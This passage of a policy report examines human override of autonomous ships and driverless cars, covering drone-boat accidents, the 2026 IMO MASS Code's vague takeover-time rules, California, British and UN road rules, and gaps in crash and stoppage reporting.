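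Finally, the researchers tried the whole sequence five times on a small research vessel in a harbour, with a diver's flag as the hazard and an operator at a remote workstation. They raised the alert by hand. The vessel followed the chosen path and the operators took over with the joystick, but the model needed about 30 seconds to choose the path. An operator who was ready in 20 seconds would have been in control before the manoeuvre began. A container ship at 18 knots would travel almost 280 metres in the time the model took. The researchers recommend a model that chooses in under ten seconds and keeps reassessing the scene, which seems the minimum for a ship already under way. Their tests assumed a vessel that started from rest, in a sheltered harbour and in good visibility.

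The operators asked for a permanent, obvious display of the current mode and who was in control. They also found it hard to divide their attention between the map and the camera picture, and preferred short phrases to blocks of text.

The joystick itself deserves a closer look. The system combines the automation's command $\tau_m$ with the operator's command $\tau_h$ like this:

$$\tau_d=(1-\alpha)\tau_m+(0.5+0.5\alpha)\tau_h$$

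When the operator takes over, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over a set period. At the start, the automation's command counts in full and the operator's counts for half. If the automation were commanding full force ahead and the operator ordered full force astern, the thrusters would still push ahead at half force. The two commands would cancel out only when $\alpha$ reached one third. The researchers chose this blend to make the transition smooth and let the automation resume if the signal dropped halfway through. At one knot the automation rarely needs much force, so the flaw probably did no harm in the trial. On a larger vessel, the first movement of the joystick should remove the automation's command at once, or the operator may conclude, like the crew of *Manawanui*, that something has broken.

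### Two drone-boat accidents off California

Small, fast naval craft can stop in a shorter distance than merchant ships, but they leave people less time to intervene. The US Navy had two accidents with such craft during tests off California in the summer of 2025. The public record of both consists of a short official statement, videos and anonymous accounts.

At about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The uncrewed vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

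| | Official account | Anonymous or press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| June capsizing: what happened | The vessel "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" | Broadly the same |
| June capsizing: which vessel | Not confirmed | A boat built by BlackSea Technologies |
| June capsizing: cause of the command | Not stated | Software failures and human error |
| July collision: what happened | No comment | One boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck; video shows the impact |
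| July collision: cause | No comment | Software failures and human error |

DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the official account of the capsizing, given by a spokesperson for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command. The spokesperson called the finding preliminary and did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) states that a human participant sent it, but the Navy's statement does not confirm this.

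The July accident became public in August, when Reuters obtained videos of it. A drone boat had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat by its appearance as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other as BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), which is about five metres long.

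Reuters relied on one person with direct knowledge for the causes of both accidents. That person blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Two other people told Reuters that the Pentagon had paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. L3Harris defended its product's safety. The pause suggests that officials suspected the software, but does not establish that it was at fault.

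The June accident was the opposite of the usual failed override, because the vessel obeyed a command it should have ignored. Once the engine was on, a remote operator could hardly have helped. If the vessel was 15 metres behind the support boat and accelerated relative to it at 2 metres per second squared, it would have drawn level in less than four seconds. Protection has to come earlier, from a switch on the vessel that physically disconnects the engine while people tow the vessel or work beside it. The switch would have worked whether a person or a program sent the command.

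In July, the people in charge knew that one boat was in trouble, but the danger came from another boat that was still running. It is not public whether anyone tried to stop the second boat or had a control that could stop it. When one boat in a group stops responding, the others should automatically slow down or keep clear until someone confirms that it is safe to continue, so that staff can concentrate on the fault.

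The Navy announced a safety stand-down and extra procedures after the June accident but does not appear to have published a full investigation of either accident. It has kept using the boats. Barrett (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that by July 2026 the Navy had taken a GARC into a live-fire training exercise for the first time.

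## What the 2026 code for autonomous ships requires of human control

The US Navy's drone boats fall outside the first international rules for autonomous ships, which cover only cargo ships. IMO adopted the rules in May 2026, and they took effect on 1 July. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) excludes warships and government ships in non-commercial service, so it would not have applied to *Manawanui* or the research vessel on Lake Erie either. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) lists the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, but IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable.

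The Code is not mandatory and sets out what owners, designers and operators "should" do. It supplements the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, which remains binding. The Code's influence depends on the flag state, the country where a ship is registered. If the flag state's maritime authority considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for a ship's autonomous or remote functions, it can use the Code to decide whether to certify the ship.

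To get approval, an owner must write a "concept of operations", which describes what the software does, who supervises it and from where, and in what conditions the ship can operate. The ship then goes through full-scale tests, which simulation cannot replace. The remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates.

### The master and the override

Under the code, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, whatever mode it is in. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but only if nobody is on board. A voyage can have several masters in succession, but only one at a time.

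Under the code, the master, any crew and the remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. They should always be prepared to take over from the software "without risk to the outcome of the task", a standard that few of the takeovers in experiments or accidents would meet.

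The override should be simple to operate, work independently of the system it overrides and let a person take control immediately. Independence matters because a command that has to pass through frozen software may never reach the rudder. The autopilot button on *Manawanui* would have met much of this standard, but the crew did not think to press it in time.

Under the code, software should also give operators timely indicators of what it is doing and confirm their commands where necessary. Remote operators should know which systems they can control. Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore should clearly show which place has control. A similar rule for consoles on the same bridge would have helped the crews of *John S. McCain* and *Jack Edwards*.

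It would have helped less on *Manawanui*, where the crew was wrong about the mode, not the place. The Code's examples of alerts an autonomous ship needs include equipment failure and leaving the conditions the system was designed for, but not the ship's failure to follow an order. The list is not exhaustive, so a flag state could and should require such an alert.

The Code's provisions are looser for operators who oversee several ships. Their screens should sort alerts by ship and let operators pass some ships' alerts to a colleague. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm, which would apply to an event at sea like the San Francisco blackout. But the Code doesn't limit the number of ships per operator. Instead, the flag state approves a watchkeeping plan, and it may need to review its approval if a centre cleared for one ship takes on a second.

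### The link, handovers and records

The delay, capacity and reliability of the link between ship and shore should be good enough for safe operation. The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity does fall, the most important data should get through first. Operators should monitor the link and, if necessary, put the ship into a "fallback state", the Code's counterpart to a minimal risk condition.

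When command passes from one master to another ashore, the incoming master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking responsibility. The ship should remain under control throughout the transfer.

The ship's systems should keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what the remote operators and the software did. Flag states and accident investigators can request these records. Thirty days is enough after a collision, when investigators arrive quickly, but it may be too short for an override that failed without causing harm, because the data could be gone before anyone outside the company hears about the failure.

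Only some of these duties come with a number:

| Subject | What the Code sets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Command | One responsible master at a time | 1 |
| Place of control | One location at a time | 1 |
| Link failures | Full capacity after a single failure | 1 |
| Records | Kept for a set period | At least 30 days |
| Takeover | "Ample time and sufficient information" | None |
| Override | Control "immediately" | None |
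| Change of master | "Sufficient time, resources and procedures" | None |
| Link delay | "Adequate" quality of service | None |
| Ships per operator | Enough operators for safe operation | None |

The only duration in the table applies to records, which are used after something has gone wrong. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) describes the first two parts of the Code as prescriptive and only the third as goal-based. The phrase "ample time" is in the second part, but it guarantees a ship's master no minimum time. By comparison, a driver in a working Level 3 car gets at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop.

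### A remote master with a failing link

An invented case shows how the provisions would work together. A master ashore commands a cargo ship that is following a coast at 12 knots (6.17 metres per second) with nobody on board. The ship's mobile link has failed, and heavy rain is now weakening the satellite link that replaced it. The master receives a still picture every 30 seconds instead of video.

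The automation detects a fishing boat 1.5 nautical miles (2,778 metres) ahead, plans to pass close behind it and alerts the master. A net is floating just behind the boat, and the software cannot recognise nets. To clear it, the ship must start turning at least 800 metres away, so the time budget is

$$\frac{2778-800}{6.17}\approx 320\ \text{seconds,}$$

or 5 minutes 20 seconds.

With good video, the master would need 2 minutes to spot the net's floats and order a turn. With still pictures, this takes 4 minutes 45 seconds. The first command gets lost, and the master waits 45 seconds for a confirmation before sending it again. The ship starts to turn 5 minutes 30 seconds after the alert, 10 seconds too late.

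It is hard to say whether this ship complied with the Code. It had a responsible human master and an override that was simple to use. The owner could argue that more than five minutes was ample, since the master needed two in trials and experienced captains say they need about three in an emergency. An investigator could reply that it was not ample with the link in that condition, and nothing in the Code settles which of them is right.

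The override did not give the master immediate control because the command had to travel over the failing link. It is less clear whether the override was independent, because the Code requires an override to be independent of the system it controls but does not explicitly require a separate link.

The satellite link took over after the first failure, as it should have. The rain was a second failure. Under the Code, the ship's own approval documents determine when the operators should have put it into a fallback state. If those documents had required the operators to slow to 4 knots whenever they lost live video, the time budget would have been about 16 minutes, assuming that the ship needed the same distance to turn. Even with the lost command, the master would have had more than ten minutes to spare.

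### The capability gap

The master in this case was responsible for the ship but could not control it in time. Leite Neves da Luz, who researches the law of the sea at Dalhousie University in Canada, calls this a "capability gap" in his paper *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. A common worry about autonomous machines is a "responsibility gap", in which no person is answerable for what the machine does. The Code largely avoids a responsibility gap in day-to-day operation by always requiring a master, although it does not decide who is liable in court. Leite Neves da Luz thinks the more precise risk is that the master lacks the information, time, authority or means to do the job.

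This is close to Flemisch and colleagues' rule against giving anyone more responsibility than authority or ability. It also suggests that a master ashore whose name is on the paperwork could easily take the blame and end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Leite Neves da Luz divides control into four dimensions, which he calls epistemic, temporal, organisational and evidentiary. He does not discuss particular accidents, but each dimension fits at least one:

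| Dimension | What the master needs | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accurate, timely information that a person can understand | *Manawanui*'s crew did not know the autopilot was on |
| Time | A real opportunity to intervene | No remote command could have reached the Cruise car before it moved off again |
| Organisation | Clear lines of authority between master, operators, crew and company | *John S. McCain*'s crew did not know which station was steering |
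| Evidence | Records showing what happened and whether anyone could have intervened | No public record shows whether anyone tried to stop the second drone boat off California |

He thinks the master knows enough if the master can judge whether an output is reliable in the current conditions, even without being able to follow every step of the software's computation. In the invented case, a note on the screen that the software could not detect nets would have been far more useful to the master than knowing how it had identified the fishing boat.

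The four dimensions are a good checklist for a regulator, but they do not specify how much of each is enough. They also overlap, since a poor link reduces both knowledge and time. None of them clearly covers the ship's physical equipment, even though the definition of the capability gap includes the means to intervene. A master might know exactly what is happening and have plenty of time, a clear chain of command and full records, but still have no way to lift someone out of the water.

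### Flag-state control and the duty to rescue

Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires every flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships and to make sure that each has a properly qualified master and officers. Leite Neves da Luz argues that, under the convention, a master's legal authority to command does not come from being on the bridge. On this reading, a state can allow a master to work ashore if the master has effective control of the ship.

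The Code's provisions on approval, staffing, links, handovers and overrides give flag states a common way to check this, but following the Code does not prove that a state has met its duty. Article 94 also requires states to conform to "generally accepted" international rules, and Leite Neves da Luz warns against assuming that a non-mandatory code is one of them. In the invented case, the flag state could point to a qualified master and valid certificates, but nobody had effective control of the ship for five minutes.

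Article 98 requires states to make the masters of their ships help people in danger at sea and, when told of someone in distress, go to their aid as fast as possible where this can reasonably be expected. Under the Code, each ship should have a plan that enables its master to do this. People in the water should be able to use the ship's rescue equipment safely without a crew to help them. Once on board, they should have somewhere safe to stay and a way to talk to the remote operations centre.

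The word "reasonably" leaves a loophole. An owner could argue that little can be expected of a ship with no crew and only a ladder over the side, which an exhausted swimmer may be unable to climb. The Code narrows it by requiring a plan, but does not specify what equipment the ship should carry. Flag states should test the plan with people in the water before they certify a ship.

The rescue provisions also seem to conflict with the rule that the master "should be physically present on board" if there are any persons on board. Read literally, this rule would apply as soon as an uncrewed ship picked up its first survivor, perhaps hundreds of miles from land. The rescue chapter provides for survivors to communicate with the centre, so the master is evidently meant to stay ashore. The mandatory version needs an explicit exception for survivors.

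### Can a ship be autonomous and constantly supervised?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the Code. The Code defines autonomous systems as ones that work without human intervention, but it also requires human oversight and minimum staffing. Friedman therefore doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. She worked from a late draft because the final text was not yet public.

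The adopted text mostly avoids a logical contradiction, because it counts a system as autonomous if, "under specified conditions", the system can decide what to do without a human. It can still do this while someone watches, just as an autopilot holds a course while an officer keeps a lookout. The text lets remote operators fill the required roles, though Friedman also reads the staffing requirement as meaning people on board.

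Companies want autonomous ships partly so that fewer people can run them, which is hard to reconcile with requiring operators to always be ready to take over. A company must either pay someone to watch each ship closely or accept that some operators who are officially ready will not be ready in practice. Close watching is also hard to sustain, as Bainbridge warned. Under the Code, companies should design watchkeeping duties "to maintain operational attentiveness", but the Code does not explain how.

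Friedman points out that UNCLOS treats pollution as something humans cause, so it is unclear how the convention would apply to a spill caused by software alone. She accepts that preserving the human role could help solve this legal problem, though ships would lose some autonomy.

Supporters of the Code reply that it is too early for detailed rules. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis argues that a voluntary code gives the industry common principles while leaving room to assess different designs and learn from experience. Kasimatis writes for DNV, a classification society that checks ships against technical standards. DNV also sells approval services for autonomous ships, so it has a commercial interest in case-by-case approval.

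In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, written for IMarEST, a professional institute of marine engineers, Liam Talbot also calls the approach sensible, because autonomous vessels range from small survey craft to large remotely operated ships. But he warns that proving a particular ship meets a requirement in the Code will still take a lot of work. Engineers have to decide which weather marks the limit of the operational design domain, how the ship will detect that it is approaching that limit, and what evidence would show that its fallback is safe. Talbot worries that if every company and regulator answers these questions separately, the industry will end up with incompatible standards.

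The Code could require each owner to state a takeover time for each ship without setting one for all of them. The supporters are right that no single time would suit both a harbour tug and a container ship in mid-ocean. The record attached to a remote operations centre's certificate already has a space for the link's performance, with bandwidth and delay as examples. Neither that record nor the ship's has a line for how long the master needs to take over, or how much warning the ship will give. Adding these two lines would not favour any technology, and it would give investigators figures to check "ample time" against.

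### The experience-building phase

IMO plans to learn from the voluntary Code during an "experience-building phase" before it writes a mandatory one. Governments and companies would report on how the Code works in practice, and IMO would use the results to revise it. The IMO committee agreed in May 2026 to hold this phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work.

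That task passed to the committee's next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). In early December, the committee had therefore not yet decided what data to collect. The draft instructions for the session include designing a reporting template and a shared data repository.

Delegations already disagree about emphasis. Some want standardised reports that are not too burdensome, and others stress that developing countries have few experts to spare. One Sea, an industry group, wants the phase to also identify barriers to adopting the technology. Another view was that the Code does not cover communication networks adequately, and that these need an oversight system like the one for maritime distress radio. The invented case supports this concern, because a master cannot control how many other ships use the same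 satellite.

Leite Neves da Luz argues that IMO should not simply count voyages completed without an accident. He proposes testing situations in which human control is likely to fail:

- a transfer of command between remote operations centres
- a degraded link
- competing alerts from several ships
- a software update that changes which tasks people and software perform
- an attempted override under time pressure
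- a rescue with no crew on board

The software update is the least obvious of these, but the ferry *Aratere* ran aground after a poorly understood steering upgrade. Some of the tests should also be combined. In the invented case, the master could have coped with a poor link alone or a five-minute deadline alone, so separate tests would have found nothing wrong.

He also expects near misses and unsuccessful interventions to be more informative than routine voyages, because they show where a master can no longer use their authority. Shahbakhsh (2026) makes a similar point in *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, written for the trade association Shipping Australia. Shahbakhsh sees the main danger as evidence that comes mostly from promotional trials in controlled conditions, which could create false confidence. Reports should include failed transfers of control and procedures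 that did not work. They should also record the type of waters, the mode and the master's location, and include operators' own accounts of what made it difficult to intervene.

Companies have little incentive to volunteer reports of failed overrides, which are bad publicity and could delay an approval. But the Code already entitles flag states to ask for a ship's records, so they don't have to rely on voluntary reports. They could require owners, as a condition of every certificate, to report each failed or late override and to keep the data until the flag state has examined it, instead of deleting it after 30 days.

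### The timetable to a mandatory code

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on the mandatory code is planned to begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

This leaves little time to gain experience. If the committee agrees on a framework in December 2026, governments will have between one and two years to collect data before drafting starts. Few ships will be able to contribute. Japan's current trials, among the larger programmes, involve four vessels and two remote operations centres. Governments can keep collecting data during drafting, but by then the basic structure of the rules will be harder to change.

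The IMO working group kept its target of adopting the mandatory code in 2030, but accepted that it may have to revisit that date and acknowledged that entry into force in 2032 was ambitious. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. Others have argued that the quality of the rules should take priority over the 2030 target. Both concerns are reasonable, because a mandatory code that still used only the phrase "ample time" would be legally binding but no clearer.

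## What road rules require and what crash reports leave out

Some road rules set the kind of time limit that IMO's Code lacks. UN Regulation No. 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop, and California now gives companies 30 seconds to answer a call from a firefighter. But for cars with nobody at the wheel, the limits mostly cover phone calls and reports, not how soon a person must be able to change what the car does.

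### Who must be able to intervene, and how fast

The main federal instrument in the United States is a crash-reporting order that sets no requirements for human control. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes in which automation of Level 2 or above was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. They must report within five days if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflated. For cars at Level 3 and above, the five-day deadline also covers tow-aways, and companies must report most lesser crashes by the middle of the following month. The order runs until April 2028, and breaking it can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

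California adopted much more detailed rules on 28 April 2026. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes the duties of remote staff. Remote assistants and remote drivers must both be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from the emergency services. They also need training and a valid driving licence, which can be foreign, so companies can keep staff abroad. These duties are mainly about stopping a car, whereas the agent in the Austin school bus case wrongly allowed one to proceed.

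The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Someone who knows the car's situation must answer the company's emergency line within 30 seconds, and people beside the car must be able to reach remote staff through the car within the same time. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that local officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

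The 30-second rule would have made a difference in the San Francisco blackout, when one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. But the 30-second limit covers only the time until someone answers the phone, and the two-minute limit covers only the time until the company sends its instruction. Neither covers the time until the car moves, which is what matters to an ambulance crew behind it. The rules also don't limit how long a car can wait for its own remote staff, and that wait stranded many of the cars during the blackout.

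Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car does not travel "autonomously" if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention, so a company could not get a car authorised by paying remote staff to watch it constantly and brake when necessary. If the car needs a "user in charge", it must give that person long enough to prepare and take control, and it must cope safely if they do not. The Act does not specify how long that is. If the car needs no such user, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

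A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 2025 as a five-year trial. It treats the remote driver as the car's driver and sets technical requirements for the car, the control station and the link between them.

The fourth major set of rules is not yet in force. A UN forum approved a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as a major step. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, expected to become Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United States belongs to a different agreement, under which the forum approved a parallel text. NHTSA's *Proposal for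 a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must take that text through its national process and may conclude that it cannot adopt the text.

The UN rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, a car with a feature that needs one must check that the user is ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a safe state if the user does not respond. In Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment, many drivers steered into a car in the next lane. The check could prevent some of these collisions if being ready means having looked at the surrounding traffic, but not if it only means having hands on the wheel.

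The UN text is weakest on remote staff. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* notes that the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". It summarises a proposal to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention in the next version. Final drafts of the amendments are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers may already rely on remote staff to satisfy the rules. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises British-proposed guidance on obeying police officers and other road safety agents, under which a manufacturer could use remote intervention or let the officer drive the car.

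| | Who must be able to intervene | Time limits | What companies must record or report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order | No requirement | None for intervention | Crashes | In force |
| California | Remote staff, who must be able to stop the car | 30 seconds to answer emergency calls; 2 minutes to direct cars out of a closed area | Crashes, some stoppages, system failures and distance driven; hard braking during testing | In force in stages |
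| Britain | User in charge, or a licensed operator | "Long enough" for a user in charge | Details left to further rules | Not fully in force |
| United Nations | Fallback user, for features that need one | User must be ready before the handover | Data on safety-related events, and reports on cars in service | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |

### Which failures would enter the records

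The Austin school bus case, a two-minute stoppage and a collision under remote driving are useful tests of these rules because someone away from the car played a part in each, or should have.

| | US federal order | California | Britain | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, no crash | No | Only if an officer issues a notice | Probably, if the car broke a traffic law | Unclear |
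| Two-minute stop, ended by an agent's answer | No | No | Not settled | Unclear |
| Collision under remote driving | Yes, if the software was driving within the previous 30 seconds | Yes | Probably | Unclear |

The Austin incident would not appear in the federal crash data, because the car touched nobody and damaged nothing. NHTSA can still ask about such events, but it has to learn of them some other way. It was already investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

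In California, a police officer who saw the car pass the bus could issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Police can issue these notices from 1 July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice identifies the car, the alleged violation, the time and the place, and confirms that the automation was on. It would not include the question the car sent or the agent's "No", so a reader would probably blame the software. The DMV could find out more by demanding video and other data from the company.

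The officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the Assembly's paper, the police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules set no penalty for receiving a notice. A company that lost a notice might therefore never have to explain it.

Britain's Act would handle an Austin-style mistake better. If an automated car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the Act calls it a "traffic infraction", whether or not anyone gets hurt, and the government must have arrangements for investigating incidents that could lead to sanctions. How much an operator would have to reveal about its remote staff is still undecided. TRL's *In-use monitoring of AVs*, a British research proposal, recommends that manufacturers periodically send the regulator data so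 that it can spot trends. Such data could expose a steady trickle of wrong answers, but only if it includes the answers.

### The stoppages that California will not count

The two-minute stoppage also falls outside the federal order, although *NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way* (Chemello, 2026) describes the agency's frustration with driverless cars that obstruct emergency crews. California, however, has a new report for stopped cars. The company must give the speed limit, how many minutes the car stood still, what the company tried before someone drove it away, and whether other cars from the same fleet stopped too. It must also disclose whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks.

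The definition of a reportable "vehicle immobilization" excludes most of the stops that matter. It covers only cases where a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. If the car waits for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on by itself, the company does not have to report the stop, however long it lasted.

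The Assembly's paper cites the blackout as an example of immobilisations that the DMV knew about only from the news and social media. The required reports would still leave out most of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo's cars made that evening. Waymo would have had to report at most the 63 that ended with someone retrieving the car, and probably fewer, since some of those cars had parked out of the way.

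A car that blocked an ambulance for ten minutes before receiving a response to its request for help would not count either. Counting any stop in a live lane longer than, say, two minutes would close this gap, and companies could easily supply the data, as Waymo did after the blackout. This would also include some ordinary traffic jams, but a company can separate those by checking whether the car had requested help.

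### Remote drivers and test drivers

The third test case, a collision under remote driving, does enter the federal data, but the order applies only if the automation was on within the 30 seconds before the crash. In Houston, a remote operator drove a Tesla into a tree stump at 3 km/h, and a car at that speed covers only 25 metres in 30 seconds. If the operator had spent a minute reversing out of the dead end before hitting the stump, the company could have argued that it had nothing to report.

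California requires crash reports in the federal format and will keep requiring them if the federal government stops. This may be useful, since NHTSA had to apply in 2026 to reinstate its approval to collect the reports. If the car had first become stuck in a traffic lane, California would also get a stoppage report, which would show that remote driving began before the crash. Neither the stoppage report nor the notice of noncompliance requires information about link delay or what the remote driver could see. An investigator would need that information to tell a slow command from a bad view.

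California also now collects less information about when test drivers take over. Until 2026, companies testing automated cars had to file "disengagement reports", which included every time a test driver had to take over for safety. Now they must report a takeover only when the driver is responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the automation from driving reliably. The definition includes "degraded" performance, so companies have some room to interpret it.

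Uber's software in Tempe did much of what its programmers had designed it to do. If the operator had looked up and braked in time, California's old rules would have required a report. Under the new rules, Uber could plausibly have argued that no report was needed because nothing had malfunctioned. The old reports did not cover commercial services like Waymo's, which was a serious gap, but they did record successful interventions. Without those records, nobody can work out what proportion of interventions fail.

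### What the car itself records

A recording can fill in what a crash report leaves out if it covers the right few seconds. An expert group working on the UN regulation agreed in April 2026 that cars must save images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft UNR submission* (2026). The Cruise car in San Francisco made its final stop 8.8 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, so if the impact was the trigger, the images would show the car dragging her but not where it stopped.

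California's deployment rules, as proposed in 2025, describe a recorder that captures the 30 seconds before a collision (California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025)). That would have been enough to reconstruct how the Cruise car came to hit the woman, but it would have missed everything the car did afterwards, including dragging her. Companies record far more than the minimum, and investigators reconstructed the dragging from Cruise's own data. The minimum matters most when a company has kept little other data or is slow to hand it over.

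Neither window suits remote assistance well. A car may send a question to a remote assistant, wait 20 seconds for the answer and act on it several seconds later. If nothing then triggers the recorder, as may well have been the case in Austin, the only record of the exchange is in the company's own logs.

### Why a low crash rate is not a measure of human control

The federal reports are still the best national source on how often driverless cars crash, but their data need a lot of cleaning. NHTSA has found that companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, or vice versa. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes involving driverless Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

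Only 22% of the Level 4 crash involvements were police-reportable or possibly so. The rest were presumably minor bumps, yet the data include them and leave out the Austin case.

When operating without a driver, Waymo's cars had police-reportable crashes 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The 40% figure is reassuring because sudden braking by driverless cars has been a common worry. The Assembly's paper cites research in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions, but these collisions can still be rare per mile if there are few crashes overall.

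The comparison may understate the difference, because it counts Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported but only those human-driver crashes that someone did report. But the researchers had to rely on the companies' own descriptions of crashes, and the companies may have played down what happened. The results also apply only to the driverless operations studied, and not, for example, to Tesla's remote drivers.

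Even a perfect crash rate would not show how well human intervention works. If a fleet's cars need human help *n* times per million kilometres, the help fails with probability *p*, and a failure leads to a crash with probability *q*, the crash rate is

$$R=R_0+n\,p\,q,$$

where $R_0$ covers the crashes that have nothing to do with human help. In an invented example, one fleet needs help 100 times per million kilometres and its staff fail once in every 100 attempts. Another needs help only twice, but its staff fail half the time. Both have one failed intervention per million kilometres. If *q* is one in ten for both, failed interventions add the same 0.1 crashes to each fleet's rate.

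The difference shows up when something unusual happens. If a flood left 1,000 cars in each fleet needing help, the first fleet's staff would fail to help about 10 of them and the second fleet's about 500, even if the rush slowed no one down. Many of those failures would not end in a crash, so they would not affect the crash rate. In the San Francisco blackout, the harm included a late ambulance and blocked buses.

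A low crash rate affects how much intervention a fleet needs. A car that rarely gets into danger gives its staff fewer chances to fail, and a rule requiring it to defer to people more often could easily make it more dangerous, as the agent's answer did in Austin. Regulators therefore have good reason to leave emergency braking to a car with Waymo's record, but much less reason to relax about questions, handovers and blocked streets, which the study did not measure. Outsiders also cannot estimate *n*, which the companies refused to disclose to Senator Markey.

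Teoh and colleagues warn that researchers cannot keep reading the reports by hand as the number of driverless cars grows. The Assembly's paper counts 927 crash reports from automated-vehicle companies in a single year. If researchers cannot keep up with those, they could not read a description of every question that a car sends to its remote staff, so data on interventions would have to arrive in a form that a computer can sort.

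### How much companies should be able to hide

Under the federal order, companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions the system was designed for), and the written description of the crash. Popa found that Tesla had withheld all three from the public for the two fatal crashes in which its cars stopped on freeways.

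Companies have a fair argument for some secrecy. A detailed description can reveal to competitors how the software interprets a scene. A report due within five days may also contain guesses that turn out to be wrong, and a company that expects them to come up in a lawsuit has reason to write as little as possible. NHTSA still gets the full text, so redaction does not stop it from investigating.

That argument is more convincing for particular sentences in the description than for the other two fields. Whether a car was within its design domain is close to a yes-or-no question, and the answer is of almost no use to a competitor. The software version doesn't reveal how the software works, but outsiders need it to judge whether an update has fixed a problem, as NHTSA tried to do after Tesla's Autopilot recall.

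Blacking out the description does the most damage because it would tell readers what a person tried to do and when. It also undermines research like that of Teoh and colleagues, which used readable descriptions to show how much safer Waymo's cars are. NHTSA tells companies to keep their redaction requests narrow, and it does not have to grant them. It should refuse requests that cover a whole description and let companies remove only the words that would reveal a design. Companies might then write less, but a short public description is more useful to outside investigators than a long redacted one.

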